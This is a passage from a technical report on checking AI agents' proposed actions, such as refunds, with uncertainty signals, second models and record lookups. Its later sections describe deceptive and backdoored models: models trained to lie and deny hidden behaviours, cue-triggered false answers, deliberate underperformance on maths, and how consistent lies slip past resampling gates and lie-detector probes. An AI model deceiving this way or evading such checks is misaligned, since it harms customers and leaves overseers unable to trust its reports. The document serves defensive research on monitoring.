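Tan and colleagues suggest that the cause could be misconceptions in the training text or biases from supervised training, but they leave the question open. The evidence is stronger for causes that researchers can change in an experiment.

Simhi and colleagues turned right answers into confident wrong ones by changing only the wording of the prompt. The order of the options can also change a model's answer. When Ding shuffled the options for 48 GPQA questions, gpt-4.1 kept the same majority answer in every order on only 56% of them, and gpt-4.1-mini on 35%. Some of the agreement among each model's samples therefore came from a preference for a position in the list.

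Chakrabarti's experiment is evidence that a model's choices after a first false claim help cause later false claims. As the model wrote, Chakrabarti reduced the probability of tokens on which it disagreed unusually strongly with a larger model. This cut the share of false claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74%. The topic's difficulty can't explain the drop, because Chakrabarti compared versions of the same answer.

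It is much less clear how many repeated errors come from falsehoods in the training text and how many from post-training that sharpens a weak preference. Some results are consistent with sharpening. The first-token probability was at least 0.5 in about 20% of the errors that Mistral 7B made despite knowing the answer, and at least 0.9 in about 20% of such errors by its instruct version. But neither this comparison nor Ding's isolates the effect of training.

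The remedy depends on the cause of the error. Reordering or rewording the input may expose an error that depends on how the input is presented. If the model has learned something false, the gate needs evidence from outside the model.

### Asking a second model

A second model can check an action without generating anything. The gate runs it on the request and the proposed action, and records the probability it assigns to each token. Suppose the agent writes a digit of an account number with probability 0.99. The second model's perplexity on that digit is 1.01 if it also assigns 0.99, but 100 if it assigns 0.01, although the agent's own entropy is the same in both cases.

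*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that this measure ranked errors better than the first model's entropy in 12 of 15 model pairs on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), a related measure raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.77 on competition mathematics and from 0.82 to 0.85 on grade-school problems. These gains are modest, and token entropy is a weak baseline.

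Consulting the second model only when the agent's own samples disagree could save money, but it would miss the errors for which the second model is most needed. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) looked at the 5% of answers with the lowest uncertainty within the first model. Even among these, disagreement with other models was significantly higher for the wrong answers than for the correct ones.

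Tan and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden states of a second model, or verifier, as it read the question and the first model's answer. The final score is

score = (1 − λ) × (score from the first model's probe) + λ × (score from the verifier's probe)

where λ is chosen on separate labelled questions. On self-consistent errors, adding the verifier raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when the probes had trained on the same question set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they had trained on the other.

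The verifier's size mattered more than its family. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ questions, a probe of the model's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825. Probes of only the verifier's hidden states scored 0.81 for two 3-billion-parameter verifiers and 0.87 for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. With the 72-billion-parameter verifier, the best λ was 1, so including Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states didn't help. A designer whose agent runs on a closed model could therefore use an open-weight verifier alone, but would still need labelled answers to train the probe.

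### When two models share an error

Checking answers against a second model won't catch errors that both models make. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. That figure comes from one pair of models, with Llama five times as large as Qwen, and doesn't measure how often Qwen repeats Llama's errors. It also excludes cases where Llama gave the same wrong answer in most but not all of its samples.

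Broader comparisons find that models' errors are much more similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

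The 60% and 9.6% figures can both be correct because they measure different things. If a checker is wrong on 16% of the questions where the first model repeats an error, and 60% of those wrong answers match the first model's, then the checker makes the same error on 9.6% of those questions. A designer needs to know this shared-error rate for the agent's own tasks.

Later studies found similar errors. Ding compared gpt-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same option on 10 of 14 questions. Gpt-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of 12, though that result could be chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The best single model was right on 90.5% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%,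 even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that every model failed on the same 5.2% of the competition problems in MATH-500. On each of 130 GPQA questions, at least one of 52 models was right. But with four options and 52 models, some right answers will be lucky guesses, and a gate can't identify which model is right.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much this similarity weakens a checker. The earlier formula for two steps both succeeding also gives the rate of shared errors, if each step's success rate is replaced with a model's rate of accepting false claims. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent models would both accept 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, when the weaker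 model accepts every false claim that the better one does.

The researchers tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false claims, mostly using probes of their hidden states. Pairing models from different families reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. When the more accurate model in a pair was wrong, the other disagreed with it only about 40% of the time.

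Suppose a second model also caught 40% of the errors that an agreement filter missed. If 12 of 100 approved refunds were wrong, it would flag about five of those 12. Even if it flagged no correct refunds, about 7.6% of the remaining refunds would be wrong. That is slightly above the 7.4% limit for skipping a $4 check on a $54 refund, and far above the limit for a $5,000 payment. Real results could be worse, since Gorbett and colleagues expect errors to be more correlated when one model judges another's output than when both judge fixed claims.

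A gate can detect some shared errors without labels by asking both models about two statements, exactly one of which must be true. For example, if a refund must go to either the card ending in 4417 or the one ending in 4471, and both models accept both "4417 is the right card" and "4471 is the right card", they share an error. In the experiments, such contradictions revealed 30 to 78% of the shared errors in the models' stated answers, after a correction for their tendency to say yes. The models gave consistent answers on the rest, accepting the false statement and rejecting the true one.

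### Checking records and running tests

A tool check avoids this problem when it gets its answer from somewhere other than a language model. For the gift-card refund, a program can look up the original payment method in the shop's database and compare it with the card in the proposed call. It can also recalculate the amount from the order's prices. If the record is correct, the program will catch a wrong card whether the agent chose it in one sample or all ten.

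The check has to start from information that the agent didn't supply. If the agent picked the wrong order and the program looks up that order's payment method, the card will match but the refund will still be wrong. The program should find the order using the customer's account and the item they named, or ask the customer to confirm the order.

For code, a project's automated tests can serve the same purpose, as they did in the earlier experiment where GPT-5 repeatedly failed to fix the same bugs. An agent that writes its own tests may build the same misunderstanding into the tests and the code, so tests written by someone else are better evidence.

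None of the above studies of repeated errors measured how many of those errors a database check or software test would catch. The main argument for these checks is that their results don't come from the model. But they cover only what someone has recorded or thought to test. For a refund, a program can confirm the card and the amount, but it often can't determine whether the customer's complaint justifies the refund, so a person may still have to decide that.

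## Deliberate deception and tampered confidence

A database check catches a refund to the wrong card whether the agent misread the policy or chose that card on purpose. The cause matters much more for signals based on the agent's own uncertainty. An agent that makes an honest error often doesn't know the right answer, so its samples may scatter over several answers. A deceptive agent may know the right answer and have a settled aim. If it aims to keep the shop's refunds low, for example, it could tell an eligible customer in every sample that the return period has expired.

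*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. Deception is broader, since a message can also mislead by leaving something out.

Kuhn and colleagues argued for semantic entropy partly on the grounds that a system whose answers have inconsistent meanings is unreliable. A model that intends to mislead can still give consistent answers, so consistency doesn't show that a model is reliable. Farquhar and colleagues limited their method to answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and a deliberate lie need not be arbitrary.

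### Occasional acts and settled ones

Two agents could have the same rate of harm in their logs, each having sent 50 of 1,000 refunds to the wrong account. The first misdirects refunds at random, with a 5% chance in every sample of every case. The second does so whenever an order has a certain feature, and never otherwise.

A gate resamples each refund five times and allows it only if all five samples match the proposal. A diverted refund from the first agent has about a one in three million chance of passing (0.05⁵). All 50 of the second agent's diverted refunds pass. The gate also holds up about 215 of the first agent's 950 correct refunds and none of the second's, so the second agent would look better on coverage alone.

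Resampling therefore protects against harmful acts that an agent takes only occasionally in a given situation, but not against those it would take every time, even if the situation is rare.

Labelled past cases may not reveal the problem either. If the feature that triggers the second kind of behaviour occurs in one order in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that none of 299 calibration cases has it. The gate could then pass its test with a 1% error limit and still allow every harmful refund of this kind.

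Some parts of a lie may still vary between samples. An agent that always refuses a refund might invent a different excuse each time, and semantic entropy would then be high if the grouping rule took reasons into account. A designer could therefore compare the reasons given in messages to customers, even if the gate ignores the free-text reason in a refund call.

If the model has information that its answer is false, other signals might reveal it, such as the model's answer to a separate question or a probe of its hidden states. A model that sincerely holds a misconception may have no such information.

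### Asking the model how true its answer is

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tested the first possibility on Qwen3-32B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-20B. After each answer, the model rated how likely the answer was to be factually correct (its reported belief) and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged (its commitment). Each rating used ten categories, which the researchers converted to numbers from 0.05 to 0.95.

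The questions came from three benchmarks. ThoughtCrime offers choices between an ethical and an unethical option, and the models almost never deceived on it unless the prompt asked for a false answer. DeceptionBench and MASK pressure the model to mislead. With a neutral system prompt, Qwen gave deceptive answers on 47% of DeceptionBench scenarios and 27% of MASK items. GLM did so on 57% and 22%, and GPT-OSS on 11% and 8%.

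The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing deceptive answers from the rest on these two benchmarks, when the system prompt contained no request for a falsehood.

| Signal | Qwen, DeceptionBench | Qwen, MASK | GLM, DeceptionBench | GLM, MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low reported belief | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Low P(True), asked separately | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Low commitment | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
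| Low average token probability | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

Reported belief was the best signal in all four columns, although P(True) nearly matched it for Qwen on MASK. For GPT-OSS on DeceptionBench, token probability scored higher than reported belief (0.75 versus 0.60), but the model gave only about 30 deceptive answers there.

The token score averages over the whole response, including the written reasoning and the ratings. As in the example of the doubtful digit, an average can hide uncertainty at one important point, so the experiment doesn't rule out a better token score. Token entropy had no consistent relationship with lying either. When the prompt asked for false answers on ThoughtCrime, average entropy rose by 0.16 to 0.23 nats for GPT-OSS but fell by 0.06 to 0.14 for Qwen. A gate that treated high entropy as a warning would have rated Qwen's responses as safer, on average,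 when Qwen had been told to lie.

Deceptive answers still received lower belief ratings when Asad and colleagues showed each model its own answer again in a fresh conversation, without the system prompt or the earlier ratings, so the prompt alone does not explain the low ratings. On MASK, Qwen's average belief rating was 0.16 for its deceptive answers and 0.77 for its other answers. On DeceptionBench, GLM's averages were closer together, at 0.56 for deceptive answers and 0.81 for the others. A gate could use the same kind of check with one extra call and no access to token probabilities.

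Results would probably be worse with a real agent, for several reasons. Many of the scenarios openly invited deception. In one, a salesperson was asked how to describe a counterfeit luxury item so that customers would believe it was authentic. Qwen proposed wording that implied authenticity without claiming it, and rated this answer 0.05 for truth and 0.75 for commitment. The low truth rating may partly reflect disapproval of the plan, since a sales strategy isn't exactly true or false.

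GPT-5 Nano, another model, also assigned the deception labels, after reading both the reasoning and the answer. Its labels matched those of human annotators fairly well, but three other models agreed with it on only 70 to 82% of a sample of 600 responses. The labels are biased towards deception that the tested model discusses openly in its reasoning, and a model that does this may be more willing to admit that its answer is false. None of the tests involved tool calls.

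### Commitment and the human reviewer

A gate should check whether a statement is true rather than how firmly the agent stands by it. When researchers told Qwen to express maximum certainty in its false answers on ThoughtCrime, its average commitment to the deceptive answers rose from 0.44 to 0.85, while its reported belief stayed below 0.08.

Training had a similar but smaller effect. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen on about 22,000 examples of choosing the unethical option, none of which mentioned confidence or told the model to deceive. Commitment then rose by about 0.10 on both DeceptionBench and MASK, which were not in the training data. With the neutral prompt, average reported belief hardly changed.

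Commitment may also matter when the gate sends a case to a person. In a blind comparison of pairs of deceptive answers, annotators judged the answer with the higher commitment rating more likely to influence them in 37 of 47 choices. The answers also differed in other ways, so commitment may not explain the preference. Still, a reviewer who reads only the agent's justification for refusing a refund could be misled, so they should also have the order record and the shop's policy.

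### False answers trained into a model

Reported belief is useful only if the model rates its false answers as false. Asad and colleagues also tested published versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Other researchers had trained these versions to answer true-or-false questions wrongly whenever the message contained an irrelevant cue, such as an informal greeting. Six combinations of model and cue worked reliably enough to include, and they produced 877 false answers.

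In five of the six, the scores still separated false answers from correct ones given without the cue. AUROCs ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 for reported belief and from 0.70 to 0.98 for average token probability. However, only the false answers in this comparison came from messages with the cue, so the cue itself may account for some of the difference in token probability.

In the sixth model, a version of Qwen2.5-72B, no score reliably separated false answers from correct ones. Its average reported belief was 0.87 for false answers and 0.89 for correct ones, and its average token probabilities for the two were almost identical. The AUROCs were 0.53 for belief, 0.50 for commitment and 0.45 for token probability.

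Asad and colleagues conclude that such models behave as if they believe the false answers, so these may not be lies. Cooney and colleagues raise a similar doubt about this group of models, which may have learned in training only to give a certain answer after a certain kind of cue, without any sense of saying something false. The false answer passes the gate either way, but these doubts make the experiment poor evidence about whether a detector can recognise a model that knows it is lying.

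### Models that verifiably hold the hidden belief

To get better evidence, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, each to have one of seven hidden behaviours and deny it when asked. Some deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English, and others made up academic citations. The researchers kept only responses whose written reasoning showed clear signs that the model held the relevant belief.

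They then tested whether some of these beliefs influenced the models' behaviour on new tasks. One model had learned to treat the user as female but deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form "allée". Asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender, although it wrote in its reasoning that the user was female. Across such tests, the Qwen 3.5 versions used the intended gender in 60% of cases and the Qwen 3.6 versions in 78%.

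The study compared four lie detectors. The first was a separate model that read the conversation, including the reasoning. The second and third were probes of the subject model's hidden states. One, called Apollo, read them during the answer, and the other read them when the model replied to the question "did you lie?". The fourth used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. The table compares the last three on lies that a prompt had asked for and on lies by the trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

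| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe after "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Yes-or-no probabilities | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The model that read the reasoning did much better on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Part of that advantage comes from the researchers' method of verifying beliefs, which kept only responses where the belief was visible in the reasoning. The detector could fail on a model that didn't write its belief down.

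The two probes still ranked trained lies moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.75, but their cut-offs no longer worked. The researchers had set each cut-off so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary responses. Choosing a better cut-off would require labelled examples of the agent's own lies, which a designer is unlikely to have.

The drop may have causes other than training. When the researchers used a prompt to produce the same gender-related behaviour in an untrained model, the Apollo probe and the yes-or-no classifier were also close to chance. Those two detectors seem to detect this kind of lie poorly, whether it comes from training or a prompt. The "did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so training is the more likely cause of its drop.

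The same study compared 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters and found that all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But all the lies in that comparison were prompted, so a designer can't assume that lies a model has been trained to tell also become easier to detect as models improve.

### What a weak lie detector is worth to a gate

The Apollo probe was reported to catch at least 96% of lies with a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in how the released code set the cut-off, and with the mistake corrected, the probe caught 73%. If 10 of an agent's 10,000 messages were lies, a gate using this probe would catch about seven of them and also stop about 100 honest messages. If checking each stopped message costs $4, each lie caught costs about $59, which may be worth paying if a lie could cost the shop a few hundred dollars.

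The probe would be far less useful against trained lies. With a balanced accuracy of 0.52, it would catch only 5% of them if the false-alarm rate stayed at 1%. The gate would still stop about 100 honest messages, and the cost per lie caught would rise to about $800.

Cooney and colleagues think it plausible that lie detectors will be useful as one of several tools for finding misbehaviour. They consider current methods far from supporting highly confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95% probability that it doesn't believe it has a particular goal. A gate that approves irreversible payments because a detector found no lie would depend on close to that level of confidence.

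Their experiments may even be too easy. To label a statement as a lie, researchers must first show that the model believes otherwise, which is itself a form of lie detection. Their test sets therefore contain only lies that at least one method can detect. The study also didn't train any model to defeat the detectors.

### Telling lies from honest errors in hidden states

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tried to separate lying from merely being wrong. One version of GPT-2, a small early language model, learned to answer questions correctly except when a trigger word appeared. Another learned only the wrong answers. Nyoma then measured how much of each model's hidden-state matrix was left over after its eight strongest directions:

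residual rank = 1 − (sum of the eight largest singular values) / (sum of all singular values)

The singular values measure the strength of each direction. Residual rank averaged 0.165 when the first model gave a wrong answer after the trigger, and 0.077 when the second gave the same wrong answer. In three newer models with up to 7 billion parameters, residual rank was higher for the lie than for the honest answer on all 92 facts tested.

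This is weak evidence for a usable signal. The prompts for the first GPT-2 model contained a trigger word that the second model's prompts lacked, and that alone may have changed the hidden states. The newer models mostly lied because a role-play prompt told them to. Residual rank also rises with prompt length, although in one model the difference remained after Nyoma made the prompts equally long. Cooney and colleagues found that probes that worked on prompted lies did much worse on lies that models had been trained to tell, so residual rank would need the same test before anyone used it in a gate.

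### Changing the uncertainty without changing the answer

Tampering with a model can also make a gate's signal unreliable. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) showed early on that training can change a model's uncertainty without changing its most likely answer. The researchers trained four open-weight models, with 7 to 34 billion parameters, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. A cue in the prompt then made the models spread their probability over the options.

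For example, a model might give option B a probability of 0.95 and each of five other options 0.01, for an entropy of 0.40 bits. If tampering reduced B to 0.20 and raised the others to 0.16 each, the entropy would be 2.58 bits. B would still be the most likely answer, so the model would still give it at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, it would choose B in only a fifth of samples, so the agreement score would fall too.

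With the simplest cue, uncertainty rose on every test question for three of the models and on 97% for the fourth. On medical questions, which were absent from the training data, the rate fell to 57% for Mistral 7B but stayed high for the others. Further training on 2,000 clean questions did not remove the effect from Mistral.

This experiment made models look less certain. A gate on such a model would needlessly stop more correct actions, but it wouldn't let extra errors through. Making wrong actions look certain would be more dangerous, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test that. They also considered only multiple-choice answers and expected open-ended text to be much harder to manipulate this way.

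The 2026 experiment with trained-in cues comes closer to the dangerous case. Its training changed the answers and did not target the confidence scores, yet one version of Qwen ended up as confident in its false answers as in its correct ones. Even without an attacker, ordinary training can make wrong answers look certain, for example by rewarding agreement.

A designer can't rule out tampering by testing the gate on ordinary cases, because a tampered model may behave normally unless a specific cue is present. It is safer to get model weights from a trusted source and to keep at least one check that doesn't use the agent's own probabilities. Rerunning a fixed set of cases after every model update can reveal a general change in the scores, but may miss a change that only the cue triggers.

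### Agreement gates and deceptive agents

None of these four studies measured agreement between repeated samples. Asad and colleagues tested self-reports and token probabilities; Cooney and colleagues tested probes, answer probabilities and a reader of the model's reasoning; Nyoma tested hidden states; and Zeng and colleagues changed the probabilities of answer options. The case against relying on agreement to catch deception is therefore inferred from how the agreement score works.

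Such a measurement would probably show that repeated samples of the 13 models' denials agree most of the time. Cooney and colleagues left out a fourteenth model because it didn't lie consistently enough to provide training data for the detectors, so the 13 they kept lied more consistently.

A direct test could use agents with a known harmful behaviour and record how often each harmful action recurs when the gate resamples from the same history. Researchers would report the share of harmful actions that pass the gate separately from the error rate on honest mistakes. If none of 59 independent harmful actions passed, they could be 95% confident that the gate lets through fewer than 5% of such actions by that agent. An agent with a different aim, or one that acted on the same aim more consistently, would need its own test.
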